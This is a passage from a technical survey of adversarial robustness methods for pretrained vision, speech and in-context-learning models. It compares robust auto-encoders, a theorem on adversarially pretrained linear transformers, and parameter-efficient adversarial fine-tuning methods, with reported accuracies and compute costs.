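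Mousavi and colleagues tested the three backbones on four tasks: recognising keywords, intentions, speakers and emotions. On average across the 12 backbone-task pairs, the first stage raised robust accuracy by 46.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.1. The second stage raised robust accuracy by another 4.0 points and lowered clean accuracy by another 1.1. A version of the first stage that stabilised only the last layer did 21.7 points worse. The table shows results for Wav2Vec2, the only backbone for which they also ran full adversarial fine-tuning on each task.

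| Task | Ordinary backbone, clean / robust | Both stages, clean / robust | Full adversarial fine-tuning, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 95.2% / 5.5% | 92.3% / 67.4% | 91.0% / 82.9% |
| Intentions | 94.1% / 2.7% | 91.6% / 66.7% | 90.8% / 77.5% |
| Speakers | 87.6% / 0.5% | 83.6% / 37.7% | 82.1% / 53.0% |
| Emotions | 67.5% / 0.8% | 64.0% / 29.6% | 62.6% / 38.7% |

On average, the method reached 50.4% robust accuracy, 12.6 points below the 63.0% from adversarial fine-tuning, but its clean accuracy was slightly higher. The first stage took 18.9 GPU-hours for each backbone and the second took 0.37 for each task, while adversarial fine-tuning took 10.7 for each task. At those rates, four tasks on one backbone would need about 20 GPU-hours instead of 43. The first stage takes so little compute because it starts from an ordinary backbone that someone else has already trained.

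The evaluation is stronger than in most of the image studies. The permitted noise is 30 decibels quieter than the speech, so its l2 norm is about 3% of the signal's. Mousavi and colleagues ran four attacks, each with 50 steps and two restarts, and computed gradients through the whole system. They counted an example as robust only if all four attacks failed on it. They designed two of the attacks to target this defence. One reduces the distance to the class boundary, and the other moves the mixed features as far as possible. All four need gradients, however, so the evaluation lacks a gradient-free attack like AutoAttack's Square Attack. They also ran the first stage only once for each backbone, so their error bars cover only the variation in downstream training.

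### A robust auto-encoder in front of an untouched model

Every method so far needs a robust backbone. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness*, leave an ordinary foundation model unchanged and put a small auto-encoder in front of it. An auto-encoder compresses a picture into a short code and reconstructs the picture from it. They train theirs to reconstruct pictures accurately and, through a contrastive loss, to give an attacked picture nearly the same code as the original. The foundation model receives the reconstruction, and they fit a linear classifier to the model's features with clean training.

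The auto-encoder still has to be trained against attacks on images from the downstream task, using a single-step attack for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10. The method saves computation because the attack needs gradients only through the small auto-encoder, not through the foundation model. An auto-encoder trained for one dataset didn't always work on another. On CIFAR-10, one trained on CIFAR-100 gave 10.8% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 40.3% for one trained on CIFAR-10.

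The supporting theorem bounds the loss under attack by the clean loss plus a term that shrinks as the contrastive loss falls. It assumes that the prediction changes only gradually with the code. In the system, however, the code passes through the decoder and the foundation model to produce the prediction. An ordinary foundation model can greatly amplify small differences, so the bound may be too loose to be informative.

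Liu and colleagues compared the auto-encoder method with adversarial fine-tuning of the whole foundation model on a small task, telling aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10 pictures. Under a PGD-20 attack at 8/255, the auto-encoder reached 80.3% accuracy, 15 points below the 95.4% from adversarial fine-tuning. Clean accuracy was 96.7% with the auto-encoder and 99.3% with adversarial fine-tuning.

The robustness figures may be unreliable, even though the attacks computed gradients through the entire system. On all ten CIFAR-10 classes, accuracy was 48.0% under PGD-10, 40.3% under PGD-20 and 66.1% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack includes stronger versions of PGD, so accuracy under it should almost never be higher. The undefended model, without the auto-encoder, also scored higher under AutoAttack (5.1%) than under PGD-20 (1.2%), which suggests a problem in how the attack was run. On CIFAR-100, accuracy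 was 56.6% under PGD-20 but 18.3% under AutoAttack. An auto-encoder trained without attacks scored 18.5% under AutoAttack on the same dataset, so adversarial training brought no measurable benefit on that test. For each dataset, the lower of the PGD-20 and AutoAttack figures is the safer estimate. The true robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 may be well below 40%, because accuracy was still falling as PGD took more steps.

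## A proof that robustness can carry over to unseen tasks

Clean fine-tuning can destroy robustness because it changes the parameters learned during adversarial training. In-context learning adapts a model to a new task without changing its parameters. The prompt contains labelled examples of the task, followed by an unlabelled input called the query, and the model infers the task from the examples as it processes the prompt. Large language models adapt to many tasks this way.

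Kumano proves that, in a simplified setting, an adversarially pre-trained model can use in-context learning to get arbitrarily close to the best possible robustness on unseen tasks. The examples in the prompt are unaltered, so adapting to a new task doesn't require generating attacks. The feature-stability bound of Nern and colleagues limits the damage an attack can do, but it doesn't show how close the model's robustness is to the best achievable.

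### The tasks, the attack and the model

Each task is to sort vectors of d numbers into two classes, labelled +1 and −1. An input x with label y has the form

$$x = y\,U a, \qquad a \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu,\Sigma),$$

where a is a random vector with mean μ and covariance Σ, and U is a rotation (possibly with a reflection). The two classes therefore form two Gaussian clouds on opposite sides of the origin. All tasks share the same μ and Σ and differ only in the rotation. Pre-training uses T random rotations, and a new task uses another one. The attacker may add a perturbation of l2 length up to ρ to the query, but can't touch the examples.

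The model is a linear transformer. An ordinary transformer layer compares the items in a sequence and uses a function called softmax to turn the comparisons into positive weights that add up to 1. A linear transformer leaves out the softmax, so each layer only multiplies and adds. Its input is a matrix Z with one column per example, containing x and y. A last column contains the query z, with a zero where the label would be. Each layer computes

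$$Z \leftarrow Z + \frac{1}{N}\,P\,Z M Z^{\top} Q\,Z,$$

where N is the number of examples, P and Q are trainable matrices, and M stops the query from influencing the other columns. After the last layer, the sign of the number in the query's label position gives the predicted class.

Kumano makes four assumptions:

- The mean μ is not zero, and the data vary in every direction.
- The attack radius ρ is smaller than the length of μ. A stronger attacker could move the two class centres onto each other.
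- The model has at least r layers, where r is the number of distinct variances (eigenvalues of Σ) among the directions in which μ has a component.
- The training loss is smooth and convex, falls as the score for the correct class rises, and has bounded first and second derivatives. The logistic loss, a standard choice for two classes, qualifies.

### The main theorem

The robust Bayes error is the lowest error under attack that any classifier could achieve on a task, even with full knowledge of the task. Kumano first shows that there is a single set of weights with which the model's robust error, given N examples, exceeds this minimum by at most a constant times 1/N, whatever the rotation. The model's estimate of the best direction is off by about 1/√N. Because the robust error is flat around its minimum, a small mistake in the direction raises it only in proportion to the square of the mistake,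 which gives 1/N.

The second result concerns weights that come from training. If the weights minimise the average adversarial loss over the T pre-training tasks, then, with high probability,

$$\text{excess robust error} \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} + \frac{1}{N}.$$

The bound approaches zero only if both the number of pre-training tasks and the number of examples grow. Halving the first term takes four times as many tasks, and extra examples in the prompt don't reduce it. The constants depend on the dimension, the depth and the data, and Kumano gives no values for them, so a developer can't use the theorem to work out how many tasks are enough.

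The proof also assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss, which gradient descent may not do in a deep model. Kumano proves convergence only for a two-layer model with r at most 2, where only the last layer's Q is trained and the weights stay within a fixed bound during training. In that case, the excess error has a third term, which shrinks in inverse proportion to training time.

### The most robust direction

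Ignoring the rotation, a linear classifier with weights h has a robust error of

$$\Phi\!\left(-\,\frac{\mu^{\top}h-\rho\,\|h\|_2}{\sqrt{h^{\top}\Sigma h}}\right),$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The numerator is the average score in favour of the correct class, minus the most that an attacker can take off it. The denominator is the spread of the score. The weights that minimise this error are

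$$h_\tau = (\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu, \qquad \text{with } \tau \text{ chosen so that } \tau\,\|h_\tau\|_2=\rho.$$

If Σ is diagonal with variances λᵢ, feature i gets the weight μᵢ/(λᵢ + τ). With no attack, τ is zero, and a feature with a tiny variance can get a huge weight even if its mean is small. A positive τ limits that weight.

No classifier can have a lower error under attack than h_τ. An attacker can shift every input of class y by −yτh_τ, which has length exactly ρ. This moves the class centres from ±μ to ±Σh_τ, and the lowest possible error on the shifted data equals the error of h_τ under its worst attack. Earlier researchers had proved closely related results, and Kumano uses this one as a step towards the theorem.

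A two-dimensional example shows how far apart the standard and robust directions can be. With μ = (1, 0.3), variances of 1 and 0.01, and τ = 0.5, the attack radius is 0.44.

| Weights | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard direction, (1, 30) | 0.08% | 85.5% |
| Robust direction, (0.67, 0.59) | 10.4% | 25.2% |
| Direction of the mean, (1, 0.3) | 13.8% | 26.6% |

The second feature has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of only 0.1, so it is very reliable on unaltered inputs. The standard direction relies on it almost entirely, so an attacker can put nearly the whole perturbation into that feature and move its mean from 0.3 to −0.14, on the wrong side of zero. The robust direction gives the two features similar weights. The worst attack against it reduces the first feature's mean from 1 to 0.67 and the second's almost to zero, so most of the first feature's signal remains.

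### Why the model needs depth

The formula for the robust direction contains a matrix inverse, but a linear transformer can only multiply and add. The simplest useful layer gives the query the score ξ m·z, where m is the average of yₙxₙ over the examples and ξ is a trainable number. With many examples, m approaches Uμ, the rotated class mean, so one such layer can classify only by the direction of the mean.

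The layer also updates the examples' label entries, from yₙ to yₙ + ξ m·xₙ. A second layer, with its own number ξ₂, averages over these updated labels. The total score becomes

$$\big((\xi_1+\xi_2)\,m+\xi_1\xi_2\,S m\big)\cdot z,$$

where S is the average of xₙxₙᵀ over the examples. S contains the covariance, so the second layer has brought in a multiple of Σμ. Each further layer brings in one more power of Σ, and L layers can combine μ, Σμ and so on up to Σ^(L−1)μ. To reproduce the inverse, a polynomial in Σ has to take the value 1/(λ + τ) at each of the r relevant variances, which in general requires degree r − 1 and hence r layers.

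In the example above, r is 2 and the polynomial gives

$$h_\tau = 1.974\,\mu-1.307\,\Sigma\mu.$$

A two-layer model with ξ₁ = 3.75 and ξ₂ = −0.35 has exactly this direction when the prompt contains unlimited examples. The same values work for every rotation because m and S rotate with the data.

The full proof needs more flexible layers than these. It handles the variances one at a time. Each layer except the last sets the correct response for one variance and then prevents later layers from changing it. The last layer sets the remaining response and the overall scale.

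A deep enough model is guaranteed to reach the optimum, but a shallower one may come close. In the example, a classifier that uses the direction of the mean needs only one layer, and its robust error is 1.4 points above the lowest possible.

### Standard pre-training, clean accuracy and the number of examples

With unlimited tasks and examples, standard pre-training produces the direction Σ⁻¹μ. If ρ is positive and r is at least 2, Kumano proves that this direction's robust error exceeds the best possible by an amount that more data cannot reduce. If r is 1, the standard and robust directions are the same, so standard pre-training is already as robust as possible. Adversarial pre-training therefore helps only when the useful features differ in how noisy they are, as one would expect of real data.

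Clean accuracy falls under the same conditions, even with unlimited data. In the example, clean error rises from 0.08% to 10.4%. A developer who reuses the model can't avoid this loss by writing better prompts, because the weights determine which direction the model computes.

Robust prediction may also need more examples. Kumano analyses the case in which the length of μ grows like √d and the attack cancels all but a constant part of it. To come within a fixed distance of the best possible error, standard prediction needs one example, while robust prediction needs a number proportional to √d. With N examples, the cosine between the estimated direction and the true one is roughly 1/N below 1, which lowers the score by about √d/N. The score on unaltered queries is large enough to absorb this loss, but an attack leaves only a constant amount, so N must grow in proportion to √d. With 10,000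 features, √d is 100. The gap could be smaller against a weaker attack.

### The earlier single-layer result

The theorem extends *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2025), which studies a single-layer linear transformer under l-infinity attacks. In each pre-training task, one feature equals the label, and the others have the same sign as the label but a small random size. New tasks can contain several strong features of typical size α, many weak ones of typical size β, and some that carry no information.

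They worked out the optimal weights exactly. The standard model adds up all the features with equal weight, whatever the examples contain. The adversarially pre-trained model weights each feature by how strongly it varies with the label and the other features in the examples, so strong features count for more.

Against an attack about as large as the weak features, the standard model fails once there are about α/β times as many weak features as strong ones, while the adversarially pre-trained model stays robust up to a ratio of about (α/β)². With α = 160/255 and β = 8/255, these ratios are 20 and 400, ignoring constants.

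This guarantee is weaker than the newer one because it covers only the expected margin, the average score in favour of the correct class under attack. If nine queries have a margin of −1 and a tenth has +10, the average is positive even though the model gets 90% of them wrong. Kumano bounds the error rate and allows any mixture of feature sizes instead of two fixed levels.

The single-layer model also fails if the training attack is too strong, because its optimal weights are then all zero and it gives every query a score of zero. With very many weak features, this happens at an attack budget of about half their maximum size. A simple non-linear rule that takes the sign of the largest feature would still classify the pre-training tasks correctly at budgets up to 0.5.

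Kumano and colleagues also compared in-context learning with clean fine-tuning of the same model. Fine-tuning P alone preserves the robust solution, while fine-tuning Q alone returns the model to the standard solution, which isn't robust. This proves for one model what the fine-tuning experiments on image classifiers found, that robustness depends on which parameters a developer updates. Kumano and colleagues also found that putting attacked examples in the prompt of a standard model doesn't make it robust.

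### Experiments

Kumano tested the theorem on synthetic tasks with 100 features and r = 10. A ten-layer model, adversarially pre-trained on 40,000 tasks with 100,000 examples each, essentially reached the robust Bayes error. A two-layer model came close, while a ten-layer model with standard pre-training stayed far from it. With only 1,000 pre-training tasks, the ten-layer models had the following accuracies:

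| Examples per task | Standard pre-training, clean / robust | Adversarial pre-training, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.6% / 63.5% | 84.8% / 67.8% |
| 50 | 95.1% / 52.8% | 92.4% / 75.5% |
| 100 | 98.0% / 45.1% | 93.6% / 76.6% |
| 1,000 | 98.4% / 45.1% | 94.0% / 77.6% |

More examples made the standard model more accurate but tended to make it less robust, presumably because it learned the fragile direction more precisely. Its robust accuracy also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of up to 21 points. The adversarially pre-trained model improved in both accuracy and robustness.

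These models had only four trainable numbers per layer, in a form that treats all rotations alike, so the experiment doesn't test whether an unrestricted model would learn that symmetry. Kumano and colleagues did train the full matrices of their single-layer model, with 20 and with 100 features, and the trained weights matched their predictions.

Both papers also report results on two-class image tasks, so a classifier that always gives the same answer scores about 50% under any attack.

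| Dataset | Model | Standard pre-training, clean / robust | Adversarial pre-training, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | One linear layer | 94% / 4% | 93% / 72% |
| Fashion-MNIST | One linear layer | 91% / 20% | 89% / 62% |
| CIFAR-10 | One linear layer | 68% / 21% | 64% / 34% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Six softmax layers | 77.4% / 27.6% | 67.0% / 52.8% |
| Caltech-256 | Six softmax layers | 78.0% / 23.8% | 74.6% / 62.4% |

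The single-layer models used the weights that the theory predicts, without training on images. The 34% result on CIFAR-10 is worse than always giving the same answer, although the l-infinity budget of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255.

The six-layer results are a better test of reuse. Kumano pre-trained ordinary softmax transformers on pairs of classes and tested them on pairs from ten classes left out of pre-training. Each prompt contained 50 examples of each class. Adversarial pre-training raised robust accuracy by 25 points on Tiny-ImageNet and by 39 on Caltech-256, which contains photographs of everyday objects. But robust accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet reached only 52.8%, barely better than always giving the same answer, and clean accuracy there fell by ten points.

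The transformers received each picture as 512 numbers, computed by principal component analysis (PCA), that capture the main ways the training pictures vary. The attack changed these numbers rather than the pixels. PCA only rotates the pixel data and drops some dimensions, so attacking the numbers is equivalent to an l2 attack on the pixels, apart from the requirement that pixel values stay valid. The more serious weakness is that the numbers are crude features, so even the standard models misclassified more than a fifth of unaltered queries.

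### Limits of the theorem

The theorem covers only linear attention. The softmax experiments suggest adversarial pre-training helps ordinary transformers too, but they don't show that it gets them close to the best possible robustness. No proof covers real images, which don't form two Gaussian clouds.

The theorem also assumes that unseen tasks have the same μ and Σ as the pre-training tasks. Pre-training can therefore build the relevant variances into the weights, and the model only needs the examples to determine the rotation. In the two-dimensional example, if a new task had a variance of 2 in the first feature instead of 1, the two-layer model would give that feature a negative weight and misclassify about 70% of unaltered queries. Pre-training on more varied tasks might prevent this, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

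*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) studies tasks that an adversary has shifted away from the pre-training family, again with linear attention. The capacity and the number of extra examples that a model needs both grow with the square of the shift it must tolerate, so twice the shift takes about four times as much of each. Experiments on 21 pre-trained language models showed similar trends, but very deep models gained less than predicted.

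The guarantee also fails if an attacker can alter the examples in the prompt. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) studied models that predict a number instead of a class in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*. They proved that replacing one example can make a single-layer linear transformer output any number the attacker chooses. The model adds up contributions from all the examples, so one extreme enough example can outweigh the rest. Transformers with the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model, were vulnerable too. Adversarial training made them more robust, even when the attacker altered more examples than in training. A service that builds prompts from users' data would need protection against altered examples as well as altered queries.

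Finally, the theorem covers the number of tasks and examples, but not the amount of computation. Adversarial training takes unusually little computation in a linear transformer, because a simple formula gives the worst perturbation without any attack steps. For the softmax models, Kumano had to use ten-step PGD, starting from models that had already been through standard pre-training. Training a large robust model would multiply the computation needed, as in any other adversarial training run, and Kumano suggests its developer could recover the expense through licensing.

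## Reusing a robust model with adversarial fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on clean data usually removes much of a backbone's robustness, so most researchers who report high robustness on a downstream task also use adversarial examples during fine-tuning. Any compute saved then comes from taking fewer training steps, because starting from a robust model shortens training and downstream datasets are usually small. For example, forty epochs on Caltech-256 process fewer images than one epoch on ImageNet.

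### The first claims of a saving

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, adversarially trained a network on ImageNet images shrunk to 32 pixels, then adversarially fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for five epochs. Adversarial training from scratch took 100 epochs. Compared with training from scratch, fine-tuning raised robust accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255 from 45.8% to 57.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 24.3% to 33.5% on CIFAR-100, while clean accuracy hardly changed. Adversarially training only the final layer gave 46.6% and 26.1%, slightly better than training from scratch.

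The gain did not depend on ImageNet containing the same kinds of object as CIFAR-10. When Hendrycks and colleagues removed 153 classes related to CIFAR-10's from pre-training, a smaller network lost only about one point of robust accuracy. An outside researcher attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images with 100 PGD steps and 1,000 random restarts, which lowered the pre-trained network's robust accuracy to 52.9%. This was still seven points above the network trained from scratch, which faced only the weaker attack.

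Training for five epochs instead of 100 cuts the downstream computation to a twentieth. This excludes pre-training, though, and one epoch on ImageNet covers about 25 times as many images as one on CIFAR-10.

A year later, *Adversarial Robustness* compared many combinations of clean and adversarial training. It pre-trained models on CIFAR-10 pictures without labels, using puzzles such as working out how far a picture was rotated, and then fine-tuned them on the same pictures with labels. The table gives the results for the rotation puzzle. Partial fine-tuning froze the pre-trained blocks and trained only the later ones, which started from random values.

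| Pre-training | Fine-tuning | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20, 8/255) | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Adversarial, whole network | 84.7% | 47.2% | 99 |
| Robust | Clean, whole network | 94.8% | 0.0% | 92 |
| Robust | Clean, partial | 86.8% | 18.2% | 99 |
| Robust | Adversarial, partial | 82.3% | 45.1% | 47 |
| Robust | Adversarial, whole network | 85.7% | 50.4% | 46 |
| Ordinary | Adversarial, whole network | 86.7% | 51.0% | 45 |

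Clean fine-tuning of the whole network removed all measured robustness, even though pre-training and fine-tuning used the same images. Adversarial fine-tuning from the robust model gave about three points more robust accuracy than training from scratch, in half the epochs. It took 46 to 50 epochs across the three pre-training puzzles tested.

Chen and colleagues conclude that adversarial fine-tuning provides most of the robustness and that robust pre-training mainly makes it faster. But fine-tuning was nearly as fast after ordinary pre-training on the same puzzles, at 45 to 60 epochs, so most of the speed-up didn't require robust pre-training. The saving is also uncertain, because every run followed a 100-epoch schedule and the counts are the epochs at which the best version of the network appeared. To save the remaining epochs, a developer would have to know when to stop.

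### Why updating fewer parameters saves little time

Zhao and Bagchi give the clearest measurements of the computation in each step in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* They fine-tuned a Swin transformer, already adversarially trained on ImageNet at 4/255, on Caltech-256 for 40 epochs using one Nvidia A100 GPU. The table gives their times and the computation per step predicted by counting passes through the network, with one forward pass as one unit.

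| Parameters updated | Standard training | FGSM | PGD-7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 2.26 hours (3 units) | 3.86 hours (5 units) | 13.50 hours (17 units) |
| Final layer only | 0.71 hours (1 unit) | 2.33 hours (3 units) | 11.98 hours (15 units) |

When the whole network is trained, the formula predicts that PGD-7 takes 5.7 times as long as standard training (17/3), and the measured ratio is 6.0. A standard linear-probing step needs only a forward pass through the backbone, which is one unit, because the gradient stops at the final layer. An adversarial step adds seven attack steps of two units each, so the predicted ratio is 15. The measured ratio is 16.9.

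Linear probing therefore saves two units per step whatever the attack. Based on the standard run, two units per step take about 90 minutes over the 40 epochs. The measured savings were 93 minutes with standard training, 92 with FGSM and 91 with PGD-7. Linear probing thus cuts the standard run's time by more than two thirds but the PGD-7 run's by only 11%, because every attack step still requires a forward and backward pass through the whole network.

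Linear probing on clean images could be faster still. A run of 0.71 hours means that the program passed every image through the backbone in every epoch. Storing the features after the first epoch would have cut the backbone's running time to about a minute.

A step of adversarial fine-tuning can take more computation than a step of training from scratch, because large pre-trained models are built for large images. Zhao and Bagchi enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 224 pixels, and 20 epochs of PGD-7 fine-tuning took 13.8 hours. Pan and Yao trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on the original small images for 100 epochs in under two hours, though perhaps on different hardware. A transformer trained from scratch is a fairer comparison. Zhao and Bagchi trained one adversarially on CIFAR-10, and it reached only 26% accuracy on its training data after 40 epochs, while the fine-tuned Swin reached 60.1%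 robust accuracy on test images after 20 epochs.

### Single-step attacks become stable

The attack takes most of the training time, so shortening it saves more time than updating fewer parameters. Zhao and Bagchi replaced PGD-7 with plain FGSM, which has no random start and usually causes catastrophic overfitting when a network is trained from scratch. They fine-tuned on five datasets and updated the whole network, the final layer, the bias terms (the constants each layer adds) or small extra layers called adapters.

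On the Swin transformer, fine-tuning with FGSM took about a quarter as long as with PGD-7. FGSM's average robust accuracy under PGD-10 was 0.39 points lower than PGD-7's at a budget of 4/255 and 1.39 points lower at 8/255, while its clean accuracy was 0.35 and 1.21 points higher. On a ViT, FGSM's robust accuracy at 8/255 was 1.85 points lower. The table gives robust accuracy for the Swin transformer at 8/255 on three of the datasets, and the smallest budget at which FGSM collapsed on Caltech-256.

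| Parameters updated | Caltech-256, PGD-7 / FGSM | Stanford Dogs, PGD-7 / FGSM | CIFAR-10, PGD-7 / FGSM | FGSM collapses at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 50.2% / 50.1% | 24.5% / 23.8% | 60.1% / 57.6% | 12/255 |
| Adapters | 57.8% / 56.9% | 36.8% / 35.0% | 58.9% / 56.2% | 16/255 |
| Bias terms | 57.4% / 55.5% | 37.2% / 35.9% | 52.7% / 52.3% | 24/255 |
| Final layer | 53.4% / 52.2% | 34.2% / 33.4% | 35.2% / 32.5% | No collapse up to 32/255 |

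The choice of which parameters to update affects robustness far more than the choice between FGSM and PGD-7, and the best parameters to update depend on the dataset. Compared with updating all parameters, updating only the final layer lowers robustness by 25 points on CIFAR-10 but raises it by ten points on Stanford Dogs. However, the Stanford Dogs images come from ImageNet, so the backbone had already learned features for these breeds.

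Each run's accuracy comes from its best epoch on the test images, which could hide a late collapse. Stability therefore has to be judged from the course of training, and Zhao and Bagchi report no collapse in any of their settings at 4/255 or 8/255. Their main comparisons contain 60 such FGSM runs. Pan's calculation for four runs, applied to these 60, rules out a collapse rate above about 5% if we treat all the settings alike.

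FGSM's results get worse at higher budgets even without a collapse. With linear probing at 32/255, robust accuracy was 5.0% after FGSM training and 10.9% after PGD-7. As the budget grows, the direction of FGSM's single step differs more from PGD's, so the network trains against a weaker attack. Fine-tuning the whole network at 24/255 failed with PGD-7 too, giving 2.9% robust accuracy.

Random starts and GradAlign, safeguards that matter in training from scratch, made little difference here. On Caltech-256 at 8/255, average robust accuracy was 53.7% with plain FGSM, 53.3% with a random start and 53.7% with GradAlign, which took 51% more time.

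Zhao and Bagchi suggest that freezing most of the parameters limits how far the features can change, which keeps the network from learning to resist only the single-step attack. This fits the order in which the methods collapse, and also Andriushchenko and Flammarion's account, since a frozen robust backbone presumably keeps the loss close to linear around each image. But freezing can't explain why full fine-tuning is stable at 8/255. The robust starting weights are the likely reason, though the experiments don't isolate their effect. The comparison run from scratch, which collapsed, used a ResNet-50 instead of a transformer, and Zhao and Bagchi did not try FGSM fine-tuning from an ordinary backbone.

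Fine-tuning with FGSM and PGD-7 also gave similar robustness under AutoAttack. Averaged over the four ways of updating the Swin transformer, the gap on Stanford Dogs was 0.1 points at 4/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. On Oxford Flowers, it was 0.5 and 0.4. The AutoAttack tests used 1,000 images and did not include CIFAR-10, where FGSM had lost the most under PGD-10.

The absolute accuracies are less reliable. On Stanford Dogs at 4/255, the linear classifier trained with PGD-7 had 69.0% accuracy under PGD-10 but only 52.8% under AutoAttack. The PGD-10 figures in the table are therefore useful for comparing FGSM with PGD-7, but probably overstate how robust the classifiers are.

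### TWINS: keeping the pre-training statistics

Even when fine-tuning is adversarial, the backbone may lose some of what it learned in pre-training. In *TWINS*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) first tried two known remedies on a robust ResNet-50: the forgetting penalty that Shafahi and colleagues had used with clean fine-tuning, and continued training on selected pre-training images alongside the new ones. Neither raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and both lowered it on Caltech-256, perhaps because they kept the network from learning the new task.

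TWINS preserves only the means and standard deviations that the batch normalisation layers use to rescale features. Ordinary fine-tuning calculates both from the current batch, so the values from robust pre-training are lost. TWINS trains two versions of the network that share their other weights. The frozen version normalises with the pre-training values, and the adaptive version with values from the current batch. TWINS generates adversarial images against the adaptive version, gives half of them to each version and adds the two losses. Since each image goes through only one version, a training step takes almost no extra time. The adaptive version becomes the final classifier.

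The frozen version also changes how fast the network learns. In an ordinary batch-normalised layer, doubling the weights leaves the output the same but halves the gradient. This doesn't happen when the statistics are fixed. Liu and colleagues measured larger gradients with TWINS, without a matching rise in their relative variation, and the network moved away from its starting weights faster. It also lost less robustness late in training. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy fell by 2.9 points between the best and last epochs with ordinary adversarial fine-tuning, and by 0.5 with TWINS.

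To separate the effect of the pre-training statistics from that of the larger gradients, one experiment replaced the statistics with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Accuracy and robustness fell, but on some datasets the network still did better than with ordinary adversarial fine-tuning. Both the stored statistics and the larger gradients therefore seem to help.

Across five datasets, TWINS raised robust accuracy (measured under AutoAttack at 8/255) by an average of 1.2 points and clean accuracy by an average of 2.2. Robust accuracy rose by 3.3 points on CIFAR-100, 2.1 on Stanford Dogs and 1.4 on CIFAR-10, but fell by less than half a point on Caltech-256 and on a set of bird photographs.

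### AutoLoRa: separating the clean and adversarial losses

Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli (2023), in *AutoLoRa*, found another problem with fine-tuning. Many methods, such as TRADES, train on unaltered and attacked images together. They measured the backbone gradients from the losses on the two kinds of image and found that these often point in nearly unrelated or even opposing directions, which makes training unstable and sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.

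AutoLoRa adds a low-rank correction to the backbone's weights. Unaltered images pass through the corrected network, and their loss updates the correction and the classifier but not the backbone. Attacked images pass through the backbone without the correction. The backbone learns to classify them and to match the corrected network's predictions on the unaltered versions, so it still learns from the unaltered images indirectly. After training, the developer discards the correction.

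AutoLoRa updates the whole backbone, although its name suggests parameter-efficient fine-tuning, and the correction adds about 5% more trainable parameters. It saves compute by reducing the search for settings. For TWINS, Liu and colleagues had searched over learning rates, weight decay and the weights on loss terms. Trying three values for each of two settings takes nine adversarial fine-tuning runs. AutoLoRa adjusts the loss weights according to clean accuracy on the training data and halves the learning rate when robust accuracy on held-out images stops improving, so a developer can run it once.

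Xu and colleagues compared it with TWINS and with ordinary adversarial fine-tuning, using a TRADES-like loss and a robust ResNet-50. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Dataset | Ordinary adversarial fine-tuning | TWINS | AutoLoRa |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.7% | 51.7% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.3% | 28.4% | 29.5% |
| Textures | 23.4% | 23.9% | 25.6% |
| Stanford Dogs | 12.7% | 14.4% | 17.4% |
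| Birds | 23.1% | 23.7% | 24.4% |
| Caltech-256 | 42.2% | 42.3% | 42.6% |

AutoLoRa is best on all six, beating TWINS by an average of 1.2 points. Xu and colleagues picked each method's best epoch by its robust accuracy on the test images, so all the figures are somewhat too high. TWINS also gains less over the ordinary baseline than Liu and colleagues reported. With TRADES, they found gains of 1.9 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.4 on CIFAR-10. Here the gains are 0.1 points on CIFAR-100 and almost zero on CIFAR-10, mainly because the baseline does better.

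The choice of backbone can matter as much as the fine-tuning method. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned backbones pre-trained with different perturbation budgets on CIFAR-100, with a downstream attack budget of 8/255 throughout. Ordinary adversarial fine-tuning reached 27.7% accuracy under AutoAttack from a backbone pre-trained at 8/255, while TWINS reached 26.7% from one pre-trained at 4/255. A developer with a choice of public backbones might therefore gain more from picking one trained at the right budget than from using a more complicated fine-tuning method.

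### Low-rank and sparse updates

Parameter-efficient methods have a different benefit, which is that they save memory. Training has to store a gradient for each parameter it updates, and usually one or two more numbers that the optimiser keeps between steps. It doesn't have to store these for frozen parameters.

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models through Low-Rank Adaptation* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to BLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. Its method, AdvLoRA, trains low-rank corrections on attacked pictures and freezes the original weights. Ordinary LoRA starts one of each correction's two thin matrices at random and the other at zero. AdvLoRA instead groups the columns of each original weight matrix into clusters, builds the two thin matrices from the clusters, and adjusts them until their product is close to the original weights.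 It also learns how strongly to apply the correction. Ji and colleagues argue that AdvLoRA is efficient by counting trained parameters, but that count is a poor guide to computation because every attack still runs through the full model.

*FullLoRA* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) starts from ordinary vision transformers. The researchers compared the weights of ordinary and robust models and found the largest differences in the normalisation layers, which standard LoRA leaves unchanged. Their version puts a trainable normalisation layer before each low-rank correction. They report that training about 5% of the parameters gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 within one or two points of full adversarial fine-tuning and greatly reduces training time.

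Wang and colleagues later tested that kind of claim, along with their own sparse method, SAFT. SAFT first runs one epoch of adversarial training and adds up the size of each parameter's gradient. It then updates only the top 5% of parameters in the main weight matrices, or 3.6% of all the parameters in a ViT-B. The method relies on the gradient being unevenly spread, with 5% of the parameters accounting for 68% of the total. In a trained robust model, setting the 5% with the largest gradients to zero reduced accuracy under PGD-20 from 43.6% to 3.7%, while zeroing a random 5% reduced it only to 39.5%.

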